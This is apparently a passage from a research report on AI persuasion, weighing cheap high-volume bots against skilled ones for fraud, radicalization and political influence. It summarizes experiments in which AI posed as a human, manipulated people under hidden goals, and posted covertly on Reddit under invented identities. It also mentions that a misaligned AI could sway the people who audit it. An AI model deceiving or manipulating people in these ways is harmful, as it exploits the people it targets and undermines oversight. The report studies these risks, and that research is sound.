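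These effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people made a second decision about donating, roughly four and a half months after the first, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. Fading is a serious problem for a political campaign that talks to voters long before an election, but it hardly matters to a fraudster who asks for money before the conversation ends.

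### A week of chatting with a stranger

Romance-baiting scammers spend weeks building trust. Gressel and colleagues came closer to reproducing this than a 14-minute argument about policy can. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. For a week, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with a person and with an AI agent posing as a person, for at least 15 minutes a day each. Both partners followed the same plan, which the researchers adapted from scammers' playbooks and kept platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

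Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. They reported trusting the AI more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

The percentages correspond to about 10 people who installed an app at the AI's request and about 4 who installed one at the human's. Every volunteer had both partners, so the p-value for this difference depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and p = 0.18 if none of them did.

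The requests weren't identical either. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have just preferred one app. The human partners had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular work duties, while real scam workers have months of practice and far stronger reasons to succeed. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than moving savings to an unknown trading site.

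The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, although 10 of the 32 who enrolled withdrew. A scammer's targets can stop replying whenever they like, so the experiment tested how well AI deepens a relationship but not whether it can start one.

If the AI cost less than a scam compound's workers, it would only need to match them at the early conversations, not be 2.5 times as good, for automation to pay. The experiment is weak evidence that AI is much better than people at these conversations, and somewhat stronger evidence that it isn't much worse.

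### Does manipulation beat ordinary argument?

A fraudster can use manipulative tactics that a charity or campaign would avoid, and Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested whether these tactics help. Across nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

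In policy and finance, talking to the model changed beliefs more than the cards did. In health, the model did better than the cards only at reversing people's initial preferences, and only when the researchers had told it to manipulate. Without that instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference someone already had.

The effects on behaviour were less consistent. In policy, the conversations made people more willing to sign a petition but not to donate part of their bonus. In finance, they made people more willing to stake a small bonus on their chosen investments but not to ask for a meeting with an adviser. In health, they affected neither behaviour measured. Because the comparison group also read one-sided arguments, these results show what a conversation adds to reading such arguments, and the total effect of persuasion could be larger.

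In the policy experiments, telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. But the instruction made no detectable difference to people's behaviour in any of the three areas, or to most measures of their beliefs.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. This doesn't prove that guilt makes persuasion less effective, because the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. But the pattern suggests that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to judge how dangerous a persuader is.

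Hiding the goal may matter more than any particular tactic. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. People still rated the advisers as helpful. A fivefold rise in the odds would increase the share of people choosing the worse option from 10% to about 36%, or from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

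People can learn to distrust a bad adviser only if they find out that the advice was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. Romance-baiting scams go further than withholding the answers, because they use a fake trading platform to show victims false results.

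### What personal information adds

In the 2025 political experiments, personalizing messages made them more persuasive by an average of 0.43 points, and by no more than 1 point with any method. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's own explanation of their views and trained others on data that included age, gender and political leanings. The results give little support to the assumption, made in many warnings about AI persuasion, that a system that knows a lot about someone can find the words to persuade them.

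Studies conflict on whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic details about its opponent, and messages tailored to personality can outperform generic ones, but other large studies find little benefit over a good generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so an operator with unreliable data might do better to send generic messages.

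Most of this research uses bland facts, such as age or party. A scammer might know that someone has just been widowed or is waiting for a parcel, which could be far more useful. But much of the benefit would come from choosing whom to contact and which story to tell them. In the harm identity, that raises the share of viable people among those contacted. The experiments hold the audience fixed, so they don't measure this benefit. Personal data could therefore greatly increase harm even if personalising messages makes them only slightly more persuasive. An AI might also learn to choose targets without anyone intending it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* also cites research in which models trained on users' feedback learned to target the users who were easiest to manipulate.

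The best-known test of personalised AI persuasion outside a survey is hard to use as evidence. From late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments, without users' knowledge or consent, in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They tailored some comments to guesses about the recipient's age, sex and politics. The accounts used invented identities, including that of a rape survivor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, but they decided not to publish the paper after an outcry.

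The human figure came from ordinary comments on the forum. The researchers did not randomly assign people and bots to answer the same posts, so some of the difference could come from which posts the bots answered or how much effort the human commenters put in.

### The size of the advantage

The controlled experiments used very different tasks, but the better persuader was never more than about three times as effective as the worse one.

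| Comparison | Outcome | Weaker | Stronger | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best of eight AI strategies | Extra petition signatures (points) | 16.2 | 23.7 | 1.5 | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions |
| Small open model before and after persuasion training | Opinion (points) | about 6 | about 9 | 1.5 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Campaign video and AI conversation | Support for a policy (points) | 13.5 | 20.3 | 1.5 | Chen and colleagues |
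| Average and best combination of AI methods | Opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 | 1.7 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Human and AI over a week | Installed an app | 18% | 46% | 2.5 | Gressel and colleagues |
| Ordinary person and AI | Opinion (points) | 4.7 | 12.9 | 2.7 | Hackenburg and colleagues, human experts |
| Professional fundraiser and AI | Extra donation (pence) | 6.6 | 21.3 | 3.2 | Hackenburg and colleagues, human experts |

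A ratio of 3 would be a large gain for a charity seeking donations, but it is small compared with the effect of choosing targets well, which multiplied the number of victims by a thousand in the invented example that opened this report. The lower ratios are more relevant for comparing two bots, since the rows near the bottom compare AI with people. An operator who upgrades from a mediocre model to an excellent one should probably expect an improvement nearer 1.5 than 3, if the operator's targets respond as ordinary volunteers do.

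### Is persuasion simply hard?

Sceptics can point to a long history of disappointing results. In the door-in-the-face technique, a persuader makes an outrageous request, is turned down, and then makes the smaller request they wanted granted all along. Genschow and colleagues repeated the classic experiment in 2021, and 51% of people agreed to the smaller request, compared with 34% of those who heard only that request. But Feeley and colleagues pooled decades of studies in 2012 and found that the technique gets more people to say yes without detectably making them more likely to follow through. Political advertising has tiny effects in rigorous studies, and psychologists who have looked for a class of brilliant human manipulators haven't found one.

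On this view, a brief contact with a stranger, human or bot, rarely persuades anyone to make a significant sacrifice. The greater danger is a long relationship in which someone comes to depend on a chatbot for company and advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lends this some support, describing recent research in which people who used AI for longer, and in more personal ways, were more likely to find its content persuasive. It also cites theoretical work and simulations in which the difficulty of persuading people and the cost of reaching them limit the overall impact.

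*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested chatbots that talked to Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. Many of the users were willing to talk in good faith, and a sizable minority reflected on their behaviour or even said they would change, but afterwards the users behaved no differently from a control group.

The petition experiments are evidence against the stronger versions of this view. Conversations that averaged seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Brief contact with AI can therefore lead people to act when the action is easy, but the experiments don't show how quickly the effect shrinks as the action gets harder.

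The sceptical case also concerns the average person, and people seem to differ a lot. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how much they believed a claim after every message from an AI persuader. The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs moved. In one group, 44 people barely shifted, by 0.039 on average on a scale of 0 to 1. The other 40 shifted by 0.437, mostly early in the conversation, before drifting part of the way back. The overall average of about 0.23 describes neither group well.

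This doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people, because the sorting method, k-means, divides any data into however many groups the researcher requests. Each person also had only one conversation, so those who moved a lot may be easy to persuade in general, or may not have cared much about that topic. *Just the Facts* found that 23.1% of people who had leaned towards believing a conspiracy theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Here too, one conversation can't show whether those who switched would switch on another topic.

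Some personal traits seem to affect how well people resist persuasion. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the people who best resisted the AI adviser scored highest on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. But in the contest between AI and human experts, AI's lead ranged only from 3.3 to 9.0 points across 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, and the results for the other four were too uncertain to show which side was ahead. No broad section of the public therefore looks immune to a better persuader or helpless against one.

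These comparisons would still miss an effect confined to 1 person in 10,000. The 76,977 participants in the 2025 political experiments would include about eight such people, and even if all eight moved the full 100 points, they would raise the average by only a hundredth of a point.

The ratios in the table have the same limitation. A persuader that is twice as good with the average volunteer might be no better with those eight, because a clumsy bot would have won them over anyway. It might also be 50 times better with them, if they would see through a clumsy bot but believe a good one.

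## Calculating when volume outweighs skill

Whether cheap bots at volume do more harm than excellent ones depends largely on whether a better persuader's lead shrinks or grows among those rare people. Nobody has measured this, but we can use simple models to work out what would follow in each case. The conversion rates, prices and populations below are illustrative unless a named study measured them.

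### Break-even reach

Break-even reach is how many times more people a weak persuader must contact to do as much harm as a strong one. If every success does the same harm, it depends only on the two conversion rates:

**break-even reach = strong persuader's conversion rate ÷ weak persuader's conversion rate**

If the strong persuader converts 30 people in 100,000 and the weak one converts 3, the weak one has to contact ten times as many people. Whether its operator can afford that depends on the price of a contact, so the fair comparison between two operators is

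**harm per dollar = conversion rate × harm per success ÷ cost per contact**

If the break-even reach is 10, a bot does more harm than its rival when it costs a twentieth as much per contact, but less when it costs a fifth as much. Herley's condition for the targeted attacker has the same form but uses the attacker's takings instead of the harm.

The cost per contact has to include getting the person's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reports spending $199.74 on Meta adverts that invited people to talk to a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the model. If a better model cost 20 times as much to run, or $1 per conversation, the total would rise by only 26%, to $4.63, so the better model would be worth buying if it converted 1.3 times as many people. Skill therefore has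 the advantage when attention is expensive, and volume is most likely to outweigh it when an operator can reach people for almost nothing.

### Model A: a bell curve with a threshold

Suppose people's readiness to do what the operator wants follows a bell curve, and a person acts once their readiness passes a threshold. Talking to the weak persuader raises readiness by 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much readiness varies between people), and talking to the strong one raises it by 1.

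If the threshold is 4 standard deviations above the average, the weak persuader converts everyone who started above 3.9, which is about 4.8 people in 100,000. The strong one converts everyone who started above 3, or about 135 in 100,000. The weak persuader therefore breaks even when it reaches 28 times as many people as the strong one. With the threshold at 2, it breaks even at 5.5 times as many.

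| Threshold (illustrative) | Weak persuader converts, per 100,000 | Strong persuader converts, per 100,000 | Break-even reach | Break-even reach without people who would have acted anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,406 | 50,000 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 2 | 2,872 | 15,866 | 5.5 | 23 |
| 3 | 187 | 2,275 | 12 | 41 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 135 | 28 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 66 | 163 |

The rarer the outcome, the more skill matters relative to volume, even though finding the few people who would act seems to require enormous reach. On a bell curve, people who are almost ready to act vastly outnumber those who are already ready, and mostly only a strong persuader can convert them. The gap widens as the outcome gets rarer. About 7 times as many people are more than 1 standard deviation above the mean as are more than 2 above it, and about 43 times as many are more than 3 above it as are more than 4.

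This result depends on the shape of the tail. A bell curve thins out faster and faster, while an exponential distribution thins out at a constant rate. If readiness followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the break-even reach would be about 2.5 at every threshold in the table from 2 upwards. With an even fatter tail, skill would matter less as outcomes became rarer. Researchers usually assume a bell curve because it is convenient, and experiments are usually too small to check the tail.

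The result also depends on the tenfold gap between the two persuaders. Velez and colleagues measured a gap of about that size between a chatbot that occasionally slipped in an argument and one that argued openly for a whole conversation. But when two AI systems both argue openly, the better one has usually moved volunteers farther by a factor closer to 1.5 than to 3. Suppose the weaker bot shifts people by 0.36 standard deviations, as the open conversation did. The break-even reach at a threshold of 4 is then about 2 if the stronger bot shifts them 1.5 times as far, and about 13 if it shifts them three times as far. The figure of 28 therefore applies to a choice between a very poor persuader and a very good one, which few operators still face.

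### People who would have acted anyway

The last column of the table leaves out people who were above the threshold before anyone spoke to them. Whether to count them depends on the harm. They count as victims of fraud, since even the most susceptible person sends no money until a scammer makes contact, but a campaign to persuade people to vote gains nothing from those who would have voted anyway. Leaving out people already above the threshold raises the break-even reach from 28 to 80 at a threshold of 4, because they make up about two thirds of the weak persuader's apparent successes and only about 2% of the strong one's.

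DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, review field studies using a measure that makes this correction:

**persuasion rate = extra share who acted ÷ extra share who received the message ÷ share who would not have acted anyway**

In their example, a mailing raises turnout by only 1 percentage point, but if 10% of the target group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, it persuaded half of the people it could have persuaded (0.01 ÷ 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5). According to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, this common way of calculating the persuasion rate often overstates the true rate.

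The review also provides a real example of break-even reach. In a 1998 election in New Haven, canvassing at the door had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, against 1.0% for mailing one to three cards with the same content. To persuade the same number of people, a campaign would have needed to mail about 16 times as many people as its canvassers spoke to. Much of this apparent advantage in skill disappears when every household on the canvassers' list is counted, because they contacted only 27% of them. Their persuasion rate then falls to about 4%, and the break-even reach falls to about 4.

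### Model B: a small group who respond to almost anything

Now suppose that 1 person in 10,000 will respond to almost any appeal and that nobody else ever will. The weak persuader wins over 20% of this group, or 2 people in every 100,000, and the strong one wins over 40%, or 4 in every 100,000. The break-even reach is therefore 2. A perfect persuader would win over the whole group, which would raise the break-even reach only to 5.

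An operator with $100,000 could reach a million people using a weakly persuasive model at 10 cents per contact, or 50,000 using a strongly persuasive one at $2 per contact.

| Illustrative victims for $100,000 | Weak persuader | Strong persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, threshold at 2 | 28,717 | 7,933 |
| Bell curve, threshold at 4 | 48 | 67 |
| Small group | 20 | 2 |

The weak persuader converts only a few people in 100,000 in both of the last two rows, but skill wins narrowly on the bell curve, while volume wins by ten to one with the small group.

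A real population could contain both kinds of people. With the threshold at 5, the bell curve alone gives a break-even reach of 66. Adding the small group lowers it to 3.5, because almost no ordinary people are that far out on the curve and nearly all of the weak persuader's victims come from the small group. Rarity therefore favours skill only up to a point. For the rarest outcomes, the balance between volume and skill depends on whether such a group exists.

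### Data that would tell the models apart

A single conversion rate cannot show whether susceptibility follows a bell curve or is concentrated in a small group. If a strong persuader converts 135 people in 100,000, that fits a bell curve with the threshold at 4, but it fits equally well with a group of about 1 person in 300, of whom the persuader wins 40%. The weak persuader's results in the same population would distinguish the two, since it should convert about 5 in 100,000 on the bell curve and 67 with the small group. Investigators could look for a fraud operation that switched to a better model while contacting similar people in similar numbers. If the number of victims doubled, that would point to a small group, and if it grew dozens of times larger, to a bell curve. The comparison would mislead if the operation also changed whom it contacted.

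Another test is to compare the steps of a single scam, which get harder from replying to giving personal details to paying a large sum. If susceptibility follows a bell curve, the ratio of the better persuader's success rate to the weaker one's should grow as the steps get harder, whereas if only a small group is susceptible, it should stay about the same. Experiments so far cover only the easy steps. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The AI's rate was 1.4 to 2 times as high, but stating support for a policy takes little effort.

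A third approach is to test whether the same people give in to unrelated appeals. Jones and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire measuring traits that had been linked to being easily persuaded in other settings. Within individual experiments, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to whom the AI persuaded. People with expertise in physics, logic or probability weren't detectably more resistant to bad advice on that subject either. This is some evidence against a general trait of persuadability among ordinary people. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of a small group of unusually persuadable people, because samples of volunteers would mostly miss them.

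### Running out of people

Both models assume that the operator can always find someone new to contact. In a country of 100 million people where the small-group model holds, the weak persuader can contact everyone once for $10 million, at 10 cents each, and gets 2,000 victims. The strong persuader reaches 5 million people for the same money and gets 200. With $100 million, the strong persuader can contact 50 million people and also gets 2,000 victims, while the weak one stays at 2,000 because it has no one new to contact. With $200 million, the strong persuader gets 4,000, twice the weak one's total. Volume has its greatest advantage when the budget is small compared with the population.

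Operators may run out of people willing to talk to a chatbot much sooner than they run out of people to contact. Chen, Kalla and their co-authors, who ran the Meta adverts, also calculated the cost of recruiting voters through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. It was the cheapest method they tried, at about $2.39 per conversation, but the site had only about 110,000 active American users, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. In a second round of Meta adverts, which offered people $1 to talk, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Showing it to half of all American adults would gain an estimated 57,000 votes.

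The weak operator could go back to the same people. If those in the small group who resisted did so by chance, three attempts would produce 4,880 victims for $30 million, more than the strong persuader gets for $200 million. If they resisted because that bot could never have persuaded them, the later attempts would be wasted. Repetition matters even more on the bell curve. If the small shifts added up, ten weak conversations would move a person as far as one strong conversation, for $1 instead of $2.

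*The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) argues that small effects might add up. One campaign advert is a tiny part of the political messages a person meets in a lifetime, so each advert could have a negligible effect while all of them together have a very large one. This shows only that accumulation is possible. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate and that the effect of a single exposure fades quickly.

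The effect of repetition seems to depend on the audience. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who were already favourable towards scientific authority found the messages easier to follow each time and became more likely to support action, while those who were unfavourable found them more exhausting and became less likely to do so. If fraud works the same way, repeated messages would persuade more of the people already inclined to believe them and make everyone else more resistant, which would suit an operator who needs only a few victims.

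The eight-week chatbot experiment gives little support to the idea that persuasion builds up over repeated conversations. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and saw no clear growth in the effect. They also used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Participants rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it in future, although their use hadn't yet fallen. The chatbot mentioned a policy only in passing, with a median of 54 words naming it per conversation. A romance scam builds on everything the victim has already said, so its messages are probably more likely to have a cumulative effect.

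### When one success matters more than many

Break-even reach must also account for differences in harm per success. In the $100,000 comparison, the weak persuader gets 20 victims from the small group and the strong one gets 2. If the strong one takes ten times as much from each victim, both take the same total. A tenfold difference is realistic, since it is roughly the gap between the average losses in British romance scams and purchase scams. The same total can also do more harm when it comes from fewer people. Losing £10,000 may be a disaster for one person, while 1,000 people who lose £10 each are only annoyed.

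Counting victims stops being useful when one person's decision affects many others. A minister can change a law, and a fund manager can move other people's pensions. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit it.

When only one person can make the decision, contacting more people is no substitute for persuading that one. Suppose the strong persuader has a 5% chance of getting an official to do something that costs the public $200 million, and the weak one has a 0.5% chance. The strong persuader's expected harm is $10 million, the same as if 5,000 fraud victims lost $2,000 each. But $10 million is only an average, and the public actually faces a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing $200 million. For some decisions, such as going to war, there is no sensible figure for the harm to put in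 the formula.

The weak persuader is more likely to succeed when more people can make the decision. If any of 1,000 employees could approve a payment, and the weak persuader has a 0.5% chance with each, it has a 99% chance of persuading at least one, assuming the employees decide independently and none of them raises the alarm. Protecting a post that a thousand people hold therefore means guarding against the volume of attempts as well as the persuader's skill, while the risk to a single minister depends almost entirely on skill.

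AI's advantage over human persuaders may not carry over to powerful people. The participants in Hackenburg's experiments had signed up for online studies and were talking to strangers. The researchers caution that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently. A minister also has advisers she already trusts and staff who filter her messages.

### When skill costs nothing extra

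If the best persuader cost no more per contact than the worst, every operator who could get it would use it on everyone and would no longer have to choose between volume and skill. The break-even reach would then be the factor by which upgrading multiplies an operator's victims. For an upgrade from the weak persuader to the strong one, that factor is 28 on the bell curve with a threshold of 4, and 2 with the small group. For an operator who already has a decent bot, 2 is the better guess, because the gaps researchers have measured between AI systems imply a factor of about 2 even on the bell curve.

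Operators would then differ mostly in how many people they reach. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this is already true. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Rare outcomes may be an exception, because under a bell curve a modest difference in average effect can become a large difference in conversions. That exception would mostly disappear if all operators used the same excellent model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms still control access to their users through identity checks. They also raise the possibility that people will dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, though labelling messages this way hasn't made them less persuasive so far.

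Control of the models would also matter more. If two rivals can both use the best system, its supplier can favour one of them by deciding which positions the system will argue for. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models what elites would do if they could shape public opinion cheaply. The model predicts that as the cost of persuasion falls, elites can choose the public's preferences instead of having to work around them, and opinion becomes highly polarised more quickly.

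An operator could also benefit from knowing which offer will mislead a particular person. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models an online platform that offers a user one of several products at a time. The user learns from experience whether a product is good, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning their flaws stay hidden for a while. The platform uses data on similar people to tell which products are glossy, and the user doesn't realise that it can.

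The longer a user sees no flaw in a product, the more confident they become in it and the more they will pay. An ordinary product may reveal a flaw at any time, but a glossy one shows none until its gloss wears off. If the gloss lasts a long time, the platform earns more by promoting a glossy bad product, even when the user initially thinks slightly better of another one. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform earns more by steering the user towards something better. The same data therefore harms users when misleading appeals last and helps them when those appeals fade quickly, while raising the platform's profits in both cases.

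Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when gloss lasts, adding more products can leave users worse off, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one to offer. If each product has a 10% chance of being glossy, a platform with 5 products has a 41% chance of having at least one glossy product, and a platform with 50 has a 99.5% chance. Something similar may apply to a bot that can tell many different stories, since it is more likely to have one that a given person won't see through in time. The harm in the model depends largely on users' ignorance. If users understood what the platform knew, they could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform couldn't exploit its data.

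The fake trading site in a romance-baiting scam is glossy in this sense, because it shows invented profits for weeks. But the platform in the model earns money gradually and loses sales once the user discovers a flaw. A fraudster may need the gloss to last only until one large transfer goes through, so the model's reassuring result about short-lived appeals probably doesn't apply to fraud.

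## Applying the estimate to radicalization and political influence

A fraudster gains from every extra victim. Someone recruiting for political violence may want only five people, while an election campaign may need tens of thousands of votes. An AI persuader that wins over too few people to help the campaign could therefore still be useful to the recruiter.

Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by 0.77 percentage points. Reversing that result would have required about 1 voter in 260 to switch sides. A recruiter who wants five people from a country of 50 million adults needs to persuade 1 in 10 million.

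Failed attempts also hurt a political campaign more than an extremist recruiter. If a campaign's bot wins over 1 voter in 100 and annoys another into voting the other way, the campaign gains no net votes. A recruiter who wins over five people still has them after repelling a million others. The recruiter's main problem is reaching enough people. If 1 person in 10 million would act, the recruiter has to contact about 30 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

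### Radical opinions and violent acts

Supporting violence for a cause is much more common than committing it. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, pooled 127 studies from 20 mostly wealthy democracies. They cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of people with radical opinions ever commit radical violence.

The share of people who hold radical opinions depends heavily on the question asked, and researchers have asked many different ones. Suppose that 1% of a country's 50 million adults, or 500,000 people, support political violence. Then fewer than 5,000 of them will ever commit any. Spread over 50 years of adult life, that is at most about 100 people a year, or 1 adult in 500,000.

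On the same assumptions, if a bot gave radical opinions to another 100,000 people, fewer than 1,000 of them would become violent during their lifetimes. People persuaded by a bot may be less likely to act on those opinions than people who formed them on their own, because when researchers followed up, most of AI's effect on opinions had faded within months.

Wolfowicz and colleagues also measured the correlation (*r*) of about 100 characteristics with radical opinions, intentions and acts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most correlations were small, and only a few reached 0.5 or more. Social and demographic characteristics tended to have the weakest correlations, while psychological traits and predictors of ordinary crime had the strongest. Evidence on poverty and unemployment is contradictory. One study in their review found that 90% of Palestinian terrorists had been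 in full-time work, compared with 60% of the general population.

Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, took the 12 strongest correlates of willingness to use violence for a cause, which had correlations of 0.33 to 0.52. Many of these overlap, since someone who feels their group is badly treated is also likely to be angry. To see which mattered independently, Bélanger and colleagues measured all 12 in 10,407 people from 40 countries. Three stood out:

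- moral neutralization, which means finding reasons why violence is acceptable
- obsessive passion, a commitment to a cause that the person can't set aside
- perceived discrimination against one's group

Moral neutralization and obsessive passion were also associated with violent intentions among 80 imprisoned jihadists in Spain, but the link between perceived discrimination and violent intentions was weak and uncertain.

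Willingness to use violence was fairly flat across the lower range of moral neutralization (excusing violence) and much higher above a certain level. If individuals change in the same way, a small increase in moral neutralization would not affect most people's willingness but would greatly raise it in someone near that level. But Bélanger and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they can't show that anyone changed, or that moral neutralization comes before willingness to use violence.

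A correlation of 0.5 is strong by the standards of psychology, but too weak to pick out individuals reliably. Suppose a risk factor and violent intentions have this correlation and both follow bell curves, and an investigator flags the 10% of the population who score highest on the risk factor. That group would include about half of the people in the top 1% for violent intentions. But about 95% of the people flagged would not belong to that top 1%, and most people with violent intentions never act on them.

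### Who watches extremist videos

YouTube's critics have argued that its recommendations lead ordinary viewers towards extremism. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tested this in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), using the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They labelled 974 political channels and grouped people each month by what they mostly watched.

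In a typical month, about 1 user in 2,000 belonged to the far-right group. The group shrank slightly after the end of 2016, but far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. The total audience was very large, and on average about 335,000 Americans a month watched at least some far-right content.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension in the second half of 2020. It recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended to them. Only 6.1% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels. That 0.6% is about seven people, so the true share could be as high as 4.6%.

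The heaviest viewers tended to have hostile attitudes already. The researchers had survey answers from 2018 for 851 participants, including a measure of hostility towards women. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest hostility scores watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week and people with the highest watch 51 minutes.

### Finding people or changing them

These results suggest that extremist channels mostly reach people who already agree with them. But the channels could have the same audience if they had drawn people in and made their views more extreme. How people get to the videos is some evidence of which is happening.

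If recommendations were leading viewers towards the far right, far-right videos should become more common as a session goes on. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such increase. About 36% of far-right views came directly after another YouTube video, while 41% came from a page outside YouTube. Members of the far-right group were also three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites.

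Chen and colleagues looked for what critics call rabbit holes. They counted cases in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without already subscribing to one of that type. This happened to 3% of participants, and 1% ended up on an extremist channel.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the recommendations. Some of its bots copied real people's viewing, while others followed fixed rules. Bots that relied entirely on recommendations watched less partisan content, on average, than the bots that copied people. The difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan videos, which suggests that those viewers' own choices were more extreme than the recommendations.

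The *Systematic review* of studies on YouTube and problematic content found that six out of seven studies linked recommendations to pathways towards extremist videos. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a pathway can exist without many people taking it. One of the studies, for example, showed that users could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, test accounts followed long trails of recommendations. For accounts with very right-wing histories, the average slant of the recommended videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is the far right. The experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also found little change in viewers.

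Most extremist viewing seems to reflect what people already wanted to watch, but it is much less certain that nobody becomes more extreme. Chen and colleagues point out that the most susceptible users may already have been radicalized before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. The hostility they measured in 2018 could be partly a result of earlier viewing.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that people who watched four far-right videos in one session went on to watch about 31 seconds more of such content per day than similar people who hadn't. Those four videos might have caused the extra viewing, or the viewers might already have been becoming interested. The researchers say their results describe the population and reveal little about individuals or small groups.

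Even rare rabbit holes could involve many people. If the 1% rate among participants held for all American adults, about 2.5 million people would have followed a recommendation to an extremist channel. Almost all of them would presumably have watched a video and moved on.

Extremist material can help a recruiter even if it changes nobody's mind, because it can gather people who already agree with it, just as the absurd Nigerian email gathers people who are more likely to pay. The recruiter still has to get them to act, and the base rate suggests that this is by far the harder step.

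### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The best field evidence on covert political persuasion comes from a campaign by the Internet Research Agency, an organisation close to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans on social media. The campaign was an early attempt at high-volume persuasion, carried out largely by people.

For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign. They also collected every post from the accounts those people followed, about 1.2 billion in total. From this they estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts.

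Most of those people would have seen very few of the posts. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. The top 1% is about 15 people, whose feeds must have carried roughly 30,000 Russian posts each over eight months. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents, so the agency was mostly addressing people who already favoured Trump.

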